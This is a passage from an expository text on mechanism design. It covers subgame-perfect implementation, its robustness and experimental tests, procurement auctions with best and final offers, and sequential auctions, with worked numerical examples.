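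Private channels don't help in the example from Rubinstein and colleagues, whose proof already allows the auctioneer to hide messages. To learn which half of Ann's split Ben wants, the auctioneer must still either tell him a lot about the split or ask him about an enormous number of splits. Private channels also require bidders to trust the auctioneer not to leak their messages or invent rival bids, which a public blackboard would let them check.

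## What subgame-perfect implementation promises and assumes

A designer who settles for subgame-perfect equilibrium avoids the communication that dominant strategies require. She can also, in theory, achieve almost any outcome she wants. Moore and Repullo (1988) proved in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that a game played in stages can do this if the participants know one another's preferences, even if she doesn't. But the prediction that they will reach the outcome she wants depends on strong assumptions about what they know and what they expect of one another.

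### Full and partial implementation

A *rule* specifies the outcome the designer wants for each possible set of preferences. A mechanism *partially implements* the rule if, whatever the preferences are, at least one equilibrium gives that outcome. It *fully implements* the rule if every equilibrium does.

When the participants know each other's preferences, partial implementation is almost trivial. Moore and Repullo describe a scheme in which each person reports everybody's preferences. If the reports agree, the designer carries out the rule for those preferences, and if they disagree, she imposes an outcome that everyone dislikes. Nobody gains by being the only one to change her report, so telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium, but so is agreeing on any lie. A manager might use this scheme to ask a team how hard its work is. If the workers would all be better off claiming that it is very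 hard, they will probably do so. Moore and Repullo therefore looked for full implementation.

Eric Maskin had shown in 1977 that full implementation in Nash equilibrium is often impossible, because it requires a rule to satisfy *Maskin monotonicity*. This condition says that if a rule picks some outcome, and preferences then change without lowering that outcome in anyone's ranking, the rule must pick it again. The condition prevents a designer from charging people according to what they are willing to pay. In Moore and Repullo's example, every household values a bridge at 1, and together they value it at more than it costs. If one household's value then rises to 100, building the bridge with the old contributions doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, so the rule must pick that outcome again and can't charge the household more than before.

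### A buyer, a seller and a test offer

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains Moore and Repullo's mechanism with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has a good that is worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both can see the quality, but a court can't, so they can't enforce a contract whose price depends on it. They want the buyer to pay what the good is worth to him.

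Simultaneous reports can't guarantee this. Suppose they lead to an equilibrium in which the buyer pays 10 when the good is worth 10. If both people send the same reports when it is worth 14, the seller still has no reason to change hers, because she cares only about money. The buyer's payoff from getting the good for 10 has risen by 4, and his payoff from any other result he could bring about has risen by at most 4. He has no reason to change his report either, so paying 10 is also an equilibrium outcome when the good is worth 14.

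The staged mechanism works as follows.

1. The buyer reports the quality. If he reports high, he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he reports low, the seller can accept a price of 10, which ends the game, or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and then receives a test offer to buy the good for 6. If he accepts, the seller gets the 6 and also the fine. If he refuses, she has to pay the third party 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

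The table gives the buyer's payoff first, then the seller's. It assumes that the good is worth as much to her as to him if she wins the toss.

| What happens | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports high | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer reports low, no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Buyer reports low, seller challenges, he accepts | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| Buyer reports low, seller challenges, he refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

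The buyer has already paid the fine when he considers the test offer. He compares the good's value minus 6 with half its value, so he reveals the quality by accepting if the good is worth more than 12 and refusing if it is worth less.

If the good is worth 14, the seller expects the buyer to accept the test offer, so she would challenge a low report and earn 15 instead of 10. The buyer foresees that lying would leave him with −1, so he reports high and gets 0. If the good is worth 10, the seller expects him to refuse the test offer. A challenge would leave her with −4, so she accepts his low report. In both cases the buyer tells the truth, the seller doesn't challenge him, and nobody pays a fine. This works only if the fine is greater than 8, because a buyer who lies and then accepts the test offer earns 8 minus the fine.

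The game still has a bad Nash equilibrium in which the buyer always reports low and plans to refuse any test offer, and the seller never challenges. But when the good is worth 14, refusing would cost the buyer 1, so the threat to refuse is not credible and subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium.

### How general the method is

Moore and Repullo use the same three steps for any two people whose payoffs are a value minus a payment. The designer elicits one person's preferences, then the other's, and then carries out the chosen rule. If two possible sets of preferences differ, they rank some pair of options differently, and the designer can use that pair as the test. For example, an auctioneer could give a painting to the bidder who values it most and charge her the full value she places on it. No strategyproof auction could do this, because the bidder would gain by understating her value.

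With more than two participants, it is enough for each participant to have one other person who knows their preferences and can challenge a false report. The fines can then go to a participant who isn't involved in the dispute.

Moore and Repullo also proved a more general theorem that does not need payoffs of this form. With three or more people and at least one divisible good that everyone wants, such as money, a designer can fully implement any rule in at most three stages. With two people, she can do so if she can also threaten to waste enough of the good. However, the mechanisms in this proof are far less practical than the test offer. Everyone moves at once in each stage, and people who disagree can end up in a contest where whoever names the highest whole number chooses the outcome. Moore and Repullo present these mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic". *Subgame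 perfect implementation* (Vartiainen, 2007) later described exactly which rules a designer can implement this way with three or more people.

### What the prediction takes for granted

The mechanism depends on complete information, because the seller has to know when the buyer is lying. Suppose she thinks high and low quality are equally likely, and he always reports low. If she challenged him, she would get 15 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 5.5. Accepting his report gets her 10, so she doesn't challenge him, and he always pays 10. Moore and Repullo think complete information is most plausible when no outside planner is involved, such as when two firms that can observe each other's circumstances sign a contract.

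Both people must also be rational, and each must be confident that the other is. If the good is worth 14, the seller gains from challenging a lie only if she is at least 71% sure that the buyer will accept the test offer. The buyer does better on average by lying unless he thinks she is at least 80% likely to challenge.

Subgame-perfect implementation also assumes that people correctly forecast what would happen at points the game should never reach. In equilibrium nobody makes the test offer, so nobody learns from experience how buyers respond to it. The seller must also predict the behaviour of a buyer who has just acted irrationally, contrary to the theory, by reporting low when the good is worth 14. Subgame perfection requires her to treat the lie as an isolated slip and expect him to reason faultlessly from then on. If she concludes instead that he is stubborn and will probably refuse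 the offer, she will leave the lie unchallenged, and a buyer who expects that will lie.

Finally, the buyer and seller must be unable to renegotiate, so someone must insist on collecting the fines. When the good is worth 14, a refusal leaves each of them with −2 and sends 18 to the third party. Both would rather cancel the contract. If they could do so and share the 18 equally, each would end up with −2 + 9 = 7. The buyer would then refuse the test offer, because accepting it gives him −1. The seller would get only 7 by challenging, so she would accept 10 instead, and the buyer could lie safely.

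### Slight doubts

Complete information is always an idealisation, so it matters whether the mechanism still works when information is only nearly complete. Aghion and colleagues showed that the mechanism can then fail in two ways.

Suppose the buyer and the seller each see a signal of the quality, and both signals are almost always right, but the buyer's is much more reliable. If he always reported honestly, a seller who saw a high signal and heard a low report would conclude that her own signal was wrong, and she wouldn't challenge. The buyer could then report low even after seeing a high signal. Always reporting honestly is therefore not an equilibrium, even if the chance of a wrong signal is very small.

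Aghion and colleagues proved more generally that if the designer's rule isn't strategyproof, arbitrarily small doubts can destroy the equilibrium of Moore and Repullo's mechanism in which everyone always tells the truth. A challenger who trusts an honest report more than her own information no longer checks the report, so the person reporting has the same incentives as in a sealed-bid mechanism.

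Aghion and colleagues note that the result still allows equilibria in which people randomise and the outcome is nearly right. The example has such an equilibrium if the buyer knows his value exactly, the two qualities are equally likely, and the seller's signal is wrong 1% of the time. In this equilibrium, a buyer whose good is worth 14 lies about 3% of the time, a seller with a high signal challenges about 81% of low reports, and the buyer almost always pays the right price.

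Slight doubts can also create bad equilibria, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that both signals are slightly unreliable, and that when they disagree, the low one is usually right. Then, even when wrong signals are extremely rare, there is a sequential equilibrium in which the buyer always reports low, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse a test offer if he received one. His threat to refuse is now credible. He doesn't expect a challenge, so he can interpret one as a sign that the seller saw a low signal. That would mean the good is probably worth only 10, so he does better to refuse. The seller foresees this and stays silent even when her own signal is high, so the buyer pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14.

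Aghion and colleagues proved that the same problem affects every multi-stage mechanism with finitely many possible moves, if it fully implements a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity. Under complete information, such a mechanism always has a bad Nash equilibrium that only subgame perfection rules out. Slight doubt about the facts can make the threats that support this equilibrium credible, because an unexpected move can then change what a player believes about those facts. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this theorem the main negative result about multi-stage mechanisms from the period it covers.

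One response is to ask which doubts are realistic. In the bad equilibrium, the buyer has to take a challenge from the seller as evidence that the good is worth less to him than he thought. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so it considers only a narrower class of doubts. The restriction is natural for auctions with private values, where a bidder has no reason to revise her value when a rival does something surprising. If the buyer were certain that the good was worth 14, he would accept the test offer, and this bad equilibrium would disappear.

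*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) relaxes complete information in a different way, by assuming that people have to pay to learn the facts. It proves that a designer can robustly implement any rule if this cost has a known upper limit.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, replied with "simultaneous report" mechanisms, which have two stages, fully implement any rule under complete information, and are robust to small doubts about the facts. They also rely on a weaker assumption about reasoning, called *initial rationalizability*. People start out believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on, but after a surprise they may believe anything. The mechanisms therefore work even if the seller stops believing that a buyer is rational after he behaves irrationally. The theorem from 2012 still applies, so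 for a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity, no finite mechanism is robust to every kind of doubt that the theorem allows.

### Experiments

Moore and Repullo expected people to play the subgame-perfect equilibrium of their simpler mechanisms because the participants move in turns. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. The experiment used a short game because earlier experiments had found that people carry out only a few steps of backward induction. In a 1996 experiment by Sefton and Yavas, mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages performed worse than one with 4, even though only the longer ones gave people the right incentives.

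The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and he paid half of whatever value he reported. The seller could challenge any report. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and then received a test offer of 75 if he had reported high or 25 if he had reported low. If he refused, the seller also paid 25 and the good was lost. Each subject played ten rounds in which both sides knew the value, and ten in which each saw a signal that was correct 95% or 90% of the time.

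When both sides knew the value, the later stages went almost exactly as predicted. Sellers challenged 93% of false low reports and only 4% of truthful high ones, and buyers accepted more than 90% of the test offers that followed a lie. But buyers lied about high-value goods 31% of the time, and still about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

A buyer with a high-value good earned 35 by telling the truth, 60 by lying successfully, and 20 if the seller caught him lying and he accepted the test offer. But if the seller challenged his honest report, he lost at least 25. To find out whether buyers feared such challenges, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment with 90 people and paid them for reporting accurate beliefs.

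| | Buyers' average belief | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller challenges a truthful high report | 30% | 9% |
| Seller challenges a false low report | 59% | 85% |

At the actual rates, a buyer would earn more on average by telling the truth (about 30) than by lying (about 26), but at the rates buyers believed in, he would earn about 17 by telling the truth and 37 by lying. Of the honest reports, 73% came from buyers whose beliefs implied that lying would pay better, so much of the honesty seems to have come from a dislike of lying. Buyers who lied in every round never found out how rarely sellers challenged truthful reports.

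When the experimenters removed the option to challenge high reports, lying fell to 7% in the second half of the sessions where both sides knew the value during that half. This simpler mechanism works only in settings like this one, where the designer doesn't need honest reports from both sides.

Buyers lied more often when they were uncertain about the value. With the original mechanism, buyers who saw a high signal reported a low one 46% of the time when signals were wrong 5% of the time, and 52% of the time when signals were wrong 10% of the time. They lied about as often with a 1% error rate as with a 5% rate. With the simpler mechanism and a 10% error rate, buyers still lied 27% of the time in the second half of the sessions.

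Large fines also make people angry. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that such fines provoke retaliation even when a challenge is justified. Using data from an earlier version of that study, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report estimates that subjects would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money. In their own experiment, they set the price at 60 cents so that few buyers would do it. In the game with values of 14 and 10, the price would be only about 6 cents, because a buyer caught lying can give up 1 to make the seller lose 17. A seller who expected this retaliation would not dare to challenge.

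Fehr and colleagues added this kind of retaliation to the theory and used it to design another mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. In laboratory experiments by Chen and colleagues, people mostly told the truth in a simultaneous report mechanism, whether or not they had doubts about the facts. The mechanism did better than several earlier ones, and subjects were willing to use it when they had a choice. These results suggest that the fines and the fear of false challenges caused much of the failure in the earlier experiments, and that staged mechanisms in general can do better.

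### In what sense strategyproofness is stronger

Strategyproofness requires much less of bidders, because each has a plan that is best whatever the others know or do. The buyer in Moore and Repullo's mechanism has no such plan. When the good is worth 14, he should report a high value if the seller would challenge a lie, and a low one if she wouldn't.

But a theorem about every subgame-perfect equilibrium can rule out bad outcomes that strategyproofness allows, such as the equilibrium of the second-price auction in which Ben overbids and Ann bids zero. That equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, because the only subgame of a sealed-bid auction under complete information is the whole auction. The table compares three mechanisms when the participants know one another's values.

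| Mechanism | Strategyproof | Intended outcome in at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium | Intended outcome in every subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid second-price auction | yes | yes | no |
| Serial second-price auction | no | yes | no |
| Moore and Repullo's buyer and seller | no | yes | yes |

Some evidence suggests that the extra equilibria matter in practice. *Secure Implementation Experiments* compares two strategyproof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and one with a single equilibrium, and reports clear differences in how often people played their dominant strategies.

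Dominant strategies don't have to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because dominance doesn't restrict what a bidder plans to do at points that her own earlier moves rule out. Suppose Ann values an item at 10 in an ascending clock auction. She plans to leave at 10 but, if she is still in at 11, to stay until 50. Her plan is dominant because she always leaves at 10, so the second instruction never applies. But if Ben plans to leave at 12, following that instruction from 11 would make Ann win at a loss of 2, and she would do better to leave at once. Subgame perfection therefore excludes her plan. In a finite auction, one can always replace such instructions with sensible ones without changing the outcome, so a strategyproof, efficient auction has at least one efficient subgame-perfect equilibrium under complete information.

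Ruling out every bad equilibrium is difficult even for the second-price rule. Suppose Ann values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 8, so Ann wins and pays 8. If Ben's value falls to 7, that outcome hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, but Ann now pays 7. The second-price rule therefore violates Maskin monotonicity, and no auction can produce its winner and price in every Nash equilibrium. A staged mechanism can do so in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the bidders know each other's values, but some slight doubts about those values would create bad equilibria again. A designer who cares only about efficiency has more freedom, because she can accept any prices as long as the right bidder wins. Some procurement auctions are efficient in subgame-perfect equilibrium without fines or test offers.

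## Procurement auctions with best and final offers

A company setting up an online shop needs a storefront, an accounting system, an inventory system and a delivery service that all work together. Two accounting systems are substitutes, but an accounting system and an inventory system are complements. Gkatzelis, McAfee and Paes Leme (2025), in *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers*, suspect that such mixtures of substitutes and complements are more common in procurement than substitutes alone. They designed two types of auction for these mixtures, one with a single offer from each seller and one with falling prices. Both are efficient in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, no matter how the buyer's values for the goods combine, but neither is strategyproof.

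In their model, one buyer faces $n$ sellers, each with one good or service to sell. Seller $i$ has a cost $c_i$ and a price $p_i$. The buyer has a value $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of sellers, and he buys from the set that maximises $v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} p_i$. The sellers know $v$ and one another's costs, but the buyer doesn't know their costs. All prices are in whole cents, and a seller who can't make a profit would rather sell at cost than not sell.

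### A fork or two chopsticks

Suppose the buyer would pay 100 cents for a fork or for a pair of chopsticks, but nothing for a single chopstick. One seller has a fork, which costs her 50. Two other sellers have one chopstick each, and each chopstick costs its seller 10. Buying the chopsticks gives a welfare of 100 − 20 = 80, and buying the fork gives 100 − 50 = 50.

If the sellers name their prices at the same time, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each chopstick seller asks 95 and the fork seller asks 100. The buyer takes the fork. Neither chopstick seller can change the outcome alone, because even if she cut her price to 10, the pair would cost 105.

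Now suppose the sellers name their prices in turn, with the fork seller last, and the buyer chooses the chopsticks if there is a tie. If the chopsticks cost more than 50 together, the fork seller can undercut them without making a loss. The second chopstick seller foresees this, so she keeps the total down to 50, which she can do as long as the first has asked for at most 40. The first chopstick seller therefore asks for 40, the second asks for 10, and the fork seller asks for 50. The buyer gets the chopsticks for 50.

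The buyer also buys the chopsticks if the fork seller goes first or second, but may then pay more. For example, if the fork seller goes first and asks for 80, the chopstick sellers ask for 70 and 10.

### One offer from each seller

Gkatzelis and colleagues call the first format a "Name-Your-BAFO" auction, where BAFO stands for "best and final offer". The buyer approaches the sellers in any order, which may depend on what earlier sellers have asked for. Each seller sees the earlier offers and names her price, which she can't change later. The buyer then buys the set that is best for him and pays each winner the price she named. He can break ties using any fixed ranking of sets.

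The proof of efficiency uses the following fact. Suppose the buyer would choose the set $W$ of sellers at some prices. If the prices of the sellers in $W$ then fall or stay the same, and all other prices rise or stay the same, he still chooses $W$. To see why, let $\Delta$ be the total fall in the prices of the sellers in $W$. The cost of buying from $W$ falls by $\Delta$, and the cost of buying from any other set falls by at most $\Delta$, because only sellers in $W$ have cut their prices. So no other set can become better for him than $W$, and any set that ties with $W$ now must have tied with it before.

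Next, take any point in the auction and give each seller a provisional price:

$$\hat p_i = \begin{cases} b_i & \text{if seller } i \text{ has already made an offer } b_i, \\ c_i & \text{if she has not.} \end{cases}$$

The claim is that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, play from every point onward leaves the buyer with the set he would choose at the provisional prices. The auction's rules guarantee this once everyone has made an offer.

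One step earlier, a seller is about to make an offer. Suppose the claim holds after any offer she might make. Let $W$ be the set the buyer would choose if the seller's price equaled her cost.

If the seller is in $W$, she could win by asking for her cost, so she asks for the highest price at which she still wins. Lowering a winner's price doesn't change the buyer's choice, so the winners are the sellers in $W$, just as if she had asked for her cost.

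If she is not in $W$, she could win only by asking for less than her cost, so she prefers to lose. Switching her price between any losing offer and her cost either raises a loser's price or undoes such a rise, so the winners are again the sellers in $W$.

The claim therefore holds at every earlier point. At the start nobody has made an offer, so each seller's provisional price is their cost. The buyer ends up with the efficient set, which maximises $v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i$.

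The proof also gives a way to find an equilibrium without working through the game tree. Each winner asks for the highest price at which the buyer would still choose her if everyone yet to make an offer asked for their cost. She doesn't need to know the order in which the buyer will approach them. With ten sellers and 100 possible prices, the tree has $10^{20}$ endings, but a seller can find her best offer in about seven steps by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices and working out the buyer's choice each time. That choice may be hard to compute when there are many sellers and their goods combine in complicated ways.

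### Falling prices and the option to freeze

A seller who can name a price only once has to get it exactly right, while a seller in the second format only has to accept or reject small price cuts.

1. Every seller's price starts at the same level, above all the costs.
2. The buyer works out which set he would buy at the current prices. He then approaches any seller who is outside that set and hasn't frozen her price. She either accepts a cut of one cent or freezes her price for good. Everyone sees her answer.
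3. The auction ends when every seller outside the buyer's current choice has frozen her price. He buys from the sellers he has chosen, at their current prices.

In an ordinary descending clock auction, a seller who refuses a price cut has to leave. This can break up a valuable combination even if everyone is honest. Suppose one chopstick costs 40 and the other costs 5, while the fork still costs 50. The pair is efficient because it costs only 45. All prices start at 100, and the buyer lowers the two chopstick prices evenly. When both reach 40, the pair's price is 80, which the fork seller can still undercut, so the buyer asks for another cut. The first chopstick seller refuses and leaves, which makes the other chopstick worthless, and the fork wins. If she can freeze her price at 40 instead, the other chopstick seller can go down to 10, and the pair matches the fork's lowest price of 50.

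The proof of efficiency is similar to the one for single offers. A frozen seller's provisional price is her frozen price, and any other seller's is the lower of her cost and her current price. (Gkatzelis and colleagues always use the cost, so their lemma fails where a seller has mistakenly accepted a price below her cost. Using the lower number repairs it.) When the auction ends, every seller who hasn't frozen is a winner. Replacing the winners' prices with their provisional prices can only lower them, so the buyer's choice doesn't change and the claim holds at the end.

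Suppose the buyer asks a seller to cut her price when it is above her cost. The seller can predict what will happen after each answer she could give.

| If she accepts | If she freezes | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She loses | She loses | Either |
| She wins | She wins | Freezes, to keep the higher price |
| She wins | She loses | Accepts |

If she would lose by accepting, she would also lose by freezing, because a higher price never turns a loser into a winner. In the first row of the table, the winners are the same whatever she does. In the second, lowering her price from the frozen level to her cost would not change the winners. In the third, accepting is safe because she can still freeze later, before the price falls below her cost. In every row, the winners are those the buyer would choose if her price were her cost.

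Once her price has fallen to her cost, a further cut could only make her win at a loss, so she freezes unless she would lose either way. The claim therefore holds at every point. At the start, all the provisional prices equal the bidders' costs, so the outcome is efficient.

If the buyer's valuation satisfies gross substitutes, freezing is the same as leaving, ties aside. The buyer doesn't want a seller at the price where she freezes, and later cuts in other sellers' prices can't make him want her. The auction therefore works like an ordinary descending clock, and accepting every cut down to cost is a dominant strategy. Sellers lose this dominant strategy only when the buyer's valuation violates gross substitutes, which is also when the ordinary clock can fail.

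### What the buyer pays

We can infer little about prices from the efficiency theorem. Suppose the buyer runs the descending auction for the original fork and chopsticks, starting all prices at 100 and lowering the two chopstick prices evenly. The chopstick sellers accept cuts until each price reaches 50, when the buyer switches to the pair. He then asks the fork seller for a cut.

She loses whatever she does. If she accepts cuts down to 50, one chopstick seller freezes at 40 and the other goes down to 10, so the buyer pays 50 for the pair. If she freezes at 100, the auction ends at once and the buyer pays 100. Both are subgame-perfect equilibria. This is similar to the bossiness that Schummer and Velez found in the second-price auction, because a loser determines the price without affecting her own payoff.

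The starting price can also matter a great deal. Gkatzelis and colleagues give an example with ten sellers whose costs are all zero. The buyer values each of the first eight purchases at 1. A ninth adds nothing, but a tenth adds another 1, so buying from everyone is worth 9 to him and is efficient. Suppose he buys from everyone whenever that ties with his best alternative. Any two sellers together add only 1 to the value of the other eight, so he will buy from all ten only if no two prices add up to more than 1.

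If the prices start at 1, the first seller the buyer approaches freezes immediately. Everyone else then has to go down to 0, and he pays 1 in total. If the prices start at 1/2, no two of them add up to more than 1, so the auction ends at once and he pays 5. With $n$ sellers, the two totals are 1 and $n/2$. The lower starting price costs him more because it stops one seller from claiming the whole 1 and leaving nothing for the others.

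Prices vary less when the sellers are interchangeable and each extra purchase is worth no more than the one before. Suppose the buyer ends up buying from $k$ sellers. He would drop a winner whose price was above $v(k) - v(k-1)$, the value that the last purchase adds. He would also replace her if a losing seller were cheaper. In the descending auction, if prices start high enough, each winner therefore receives

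$$\min\{\,v(k) - v(k-1),\ \text{the lowest losing offer}\,\},$$

give or take a cent. If all the losers go down to their costs, this is the VCG payment.

Gkatzelis and colleagues state that every winner's price is $v(k+1) - v(k)$ and is the same in every equilibrium, but a small example contradicts both statements. Suppose the buyer needs one unit, worth 10 to him, and the two sellers' costs are 2 and 5. The formula gives a price of 0, which is below the winner's cost. The winner actually gets 5 if the losing seller lowers her offer to her cost of 5, and 10 if the losing seller freezes her offer at 10 or more.

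VCG is a strategyproof alternative that would need only one number from each seller. In the chopsticks example, it pays each chopstick seller 40, or 80 in total.

But VCG can be very expensive when goods are complements. If the fork cost 90 instead of 50, removing either chopstick seller would reduce welfare to 10. VCG would pay each of them 80, so the buyer would spend 160 on chopsticks worth 100 to him. With best and final offers, he never pays more than the goods are worth, because he sees the prices before he decides what to buy. If the fork seller made the last offer, the buyer would pay 90 for the pair of chopsticks.

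### What the sellers have to know

In the sequence that ends with the fork seller, the first chopstick seller asks for 40 although her cost is 10. To choose that price, she has to know the other two sellers' costs. If she thought the fork seller's cost was 70, she would ask for 60, and the fork seller would win.

Uncertainty alone can have the same effect. Suppose the fork costs 50 or 90 with equal probability, and only its seller knows which. If the first chopstick seller asks for 40, the second can guarantee a sale by asking for 10, but would earn nothing. If she asks for 50, she sells only when the fork costs 90, but earns 20 on average. For any lower first offer, she also earns more on average by gambling that the fork costs 90.

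The first seller therefore can't guarantee a sale by asking for a low price. She does best to ask for 80, which leaves 10 for the second seller. Half the time the fork costs 50, and its seller undercuts their combined price of 90 and sells at 89. Welfare is then 50 instead of 80. Gkatzelis and colleagues leave open how much sellers need to know about one another's costs for the outcome to be close to efficient.

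The offers also have to be truly final. The second chopstick seller accepts 10 because she knows the first will not come down from 40. If she expected the buyer to go back to the first seller and negotiate, she would have a reason to hold out for more.

### Yes-or-no questions and honest answers

Nine years earlier, Sano (2016) studied a broader family of auctions and public decisions in *Iterative Revelation Mechanisms*. Each person has a single value for getting what she wants. The organiser asks people whether they would accept various prices, and those who get what they want pay the highest price they accepted.

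In one of Sano's examples, a government is considering a bridge that costs 20. Ivy values it at 15 and Jack at 9. The government proposes that each of them pay 10. If only one agrees, it raises that person's share by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. If both refuse, it abandons the project. If both answer honestly, Ivy accepts 10 and Jack refuses, so the shares become 11 and 9, which they both accept. But Jack can do better by refusing to pay 9, because Ivy would rather pay more than lose the bridge. In the equilibrium Sano describes, Jack keeps refusing until his share has fallen to 5. Ivy pays 15, her full value, and the government builds the bridge.

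Sano proved that an efficient subgame-perfect equilibrium exists whether the organiser raises prices, lowers them or keeps halving the range of possible values. Honest answers to the organiser's questions only have to be enough to identify the efficient outcome. The descending auction with freezing fits this description, since a seller who freezes has refused a lower price. However, the theorem guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is efficient, whereas Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of their auctions is efficient. Sano also assumes that people know one another's values. If several people answer at the same time, they must also coordinate, or they may all refuse and lose an outcome they wanted.

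A later version of the paper, *Dynamic Communication Mechanism Design* (Sano 2020), explains why bidders can't just answer honestly. If honest answers form an ex post equilibrium in an auction of this kind, nobody who has refused a price can win. Otherwise, a bidder who expected to win anyway would refuse in order to get a better price. So if an auction lets sellers freeze and still win, honest answers can't be an ex post equilibrium, and the auction can't be strategyproof either. VCG avoids the problem because a winner's payment isn't the last price she agreed to.

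For the bridge, Sano shows that honest answers form an ex post equilibrium only if the procedure amounts to a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. A refusal from anyone the government asks then stops the project, and no such procedure is always efficient.

### Stopping early in ascending package auctions

Bidders who want to buy bundles can also gain by committing early. *The Vickrey-Target Strategy and the Core in Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* (Sano, 2012) analyses auctions in which bidders raise their bids for whole bundles, again assuming that they know one another's values. A bidder who stops raising her bid can't start again, but her last bid still stands and may win, so stopping works like freezing a price.

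Suppose Kim wants only item A, which she values at 7, and Leo wants only item B, which he values at 8. Mia wants both items and values the pair at 10. If everyone bids honestly, Kim and Leo win and pay 5 each. Under VCG, Kim would pay 10 − 8 = 2 and Leo would pay 10 − 7 = 3.

The bids rise together, so Kim reaches her VCG payment first. She stops at 2 because she knows Leo is willing to pay the remaining 8 needed to match Mia. Kim earns 5 and Leo earns nothing. This is the only subgame-perfect outcome if Mia bids up to her value. But Mia will lose, so she could stop earlier without hurting herself, which creates other equilibria.

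If Kim valued A at 9 instead of 7, Leo's VCG payment would be 1, and he would reach it before she reached hers. He would stop first, and she would have to pay 9 and earn nothing. A higher value would therefore make Kim worse off. The chopstick sellers are in a similar position, because whoever commits first leaves the other to make up the difference.

The outcome in this example is efficient because each bidder wants only one particular bundle. Sano shows that a bidder who would accept any of several bundles may prefer an inefficient outcome. His example has three items, A, B and C. One bidder would pay 12 for all three, and another would pay 7 for A. Two bidders would each pay 1 for B, and two more would each pay 1 for C. Nora values B at 8, C at 6, and the two together at only 8. The efficient allocation gives her B, for a total value of 7 + 8 + 1 = 16.

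If Nora bids for B, the bidder who wants A stops at 3, before Nora reaches her own VCG payment of 4. She then has to pay 12 − 3 − 1 = 8 to beat the bid of 12 for all three items, and makes no profit. She does better to bid as if she mainly wanted C. The bidder for A then has to keep bidding until he reaches 5. Nora stops first, at 4, and earns 6 − 4 = 2. B goes to someone who values it at 1, and the total value falls to 7 + 6 + 1 = 14.

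In the auctions that Gkatzelis and colleagues study, each seller has only one thing to sell, and so has no such choice. Their proof does not cover a software firm that could supply the online shop with either an accounting system or an inventory system.

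## Selling items one after another: which equilibria can be described

In a sequential auction, a bidder who loses one item can still bid on the next, so she should pay no more for the current item than she gains by winning it rather than waiting. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (Kim, Kim and Pal, 2026) estimates that this option to wait lowers revenue from the first sale by 8–11% in Korean wholesale used-car auctions.

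For some kinds of bidders, theorists can describe the equilibria, or at least prove that they achieve much of the possible welfare. Most of these results assume complete information. When values are private, backward induction no longer solves the auction, as *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) explains.

### What winning now is worth

In the two-item example from Paes Leme and colleagues, an additive bidder lets her unit-demand rival win the first item so that she can get the second for free. Here the additive bidder is Olga, who values each item at 5, and her rival is Pete, who values either at 4. The table gives each bidder's payoff from the whole auction, before subtracting the price of the first item.

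| Winner of the first item | Olga | Pete |
|---|---|---|
| Olga | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 |
| Pete | 5 | 4 |

Winning the first item gains Olga only 1 but gains Pete 4, so he outbids her, and welfare is 9 instead of 10.

The loss would be larger if Olga valued each item at 7.99. She would still let Pete have the first, and welfare would be about 12 instead of 16. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) points out that the order of sale can't cause the loss in such cases, because the items are identical.

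### Auctions in which bidders care who wins

Paes Leme and colleagues treat each round as an auction *with externalities*, in which a bidder's payoff depends on who wins even when she loses. Let $v_i^j$ be bidder $i$'s payoff if bidder $j$ wins the current item, including what she expects from later rounds but not the current price. She would pay up to $v_i^i - v_i^j$ to win the item rather than let $j$ have it.

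With two bidders, each has only one such number, so the round works like an ordinary auction with adjusted values. With three bidders, one might pay 10 to keep an item from one rival but only 2 to keep it from another. She then has no single value for winning, and it isn't obvious that the round has an equilibrium unless bidders randomise.

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that it does if the round is a first-price auction. They did so by imagining the item passing from one bidder to another.

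1. Give the item, at a price of 0, to a bidder who would rather have it for nothing than see some particular rival get it. (If there is no such bidder, everyone can simply bid 0.)
2. If another bidder would rather buy the item at the current price than let the holder keep it, she takes it.
3. If she has already taken it from the same holder at this price, raise the price by one small step.

Bidders may take the item from one another in a cycle for a while, but the process stops because the price keeps rising and nobody pays more than she gains by winning. The last holder then bids just above the final price, and the bidder she took the item from bids exactly that price. Nobody else wants to outbid the last holder, and she doesn't want to lower her bid because she would rather pay the price than let the second-highest bidder win.

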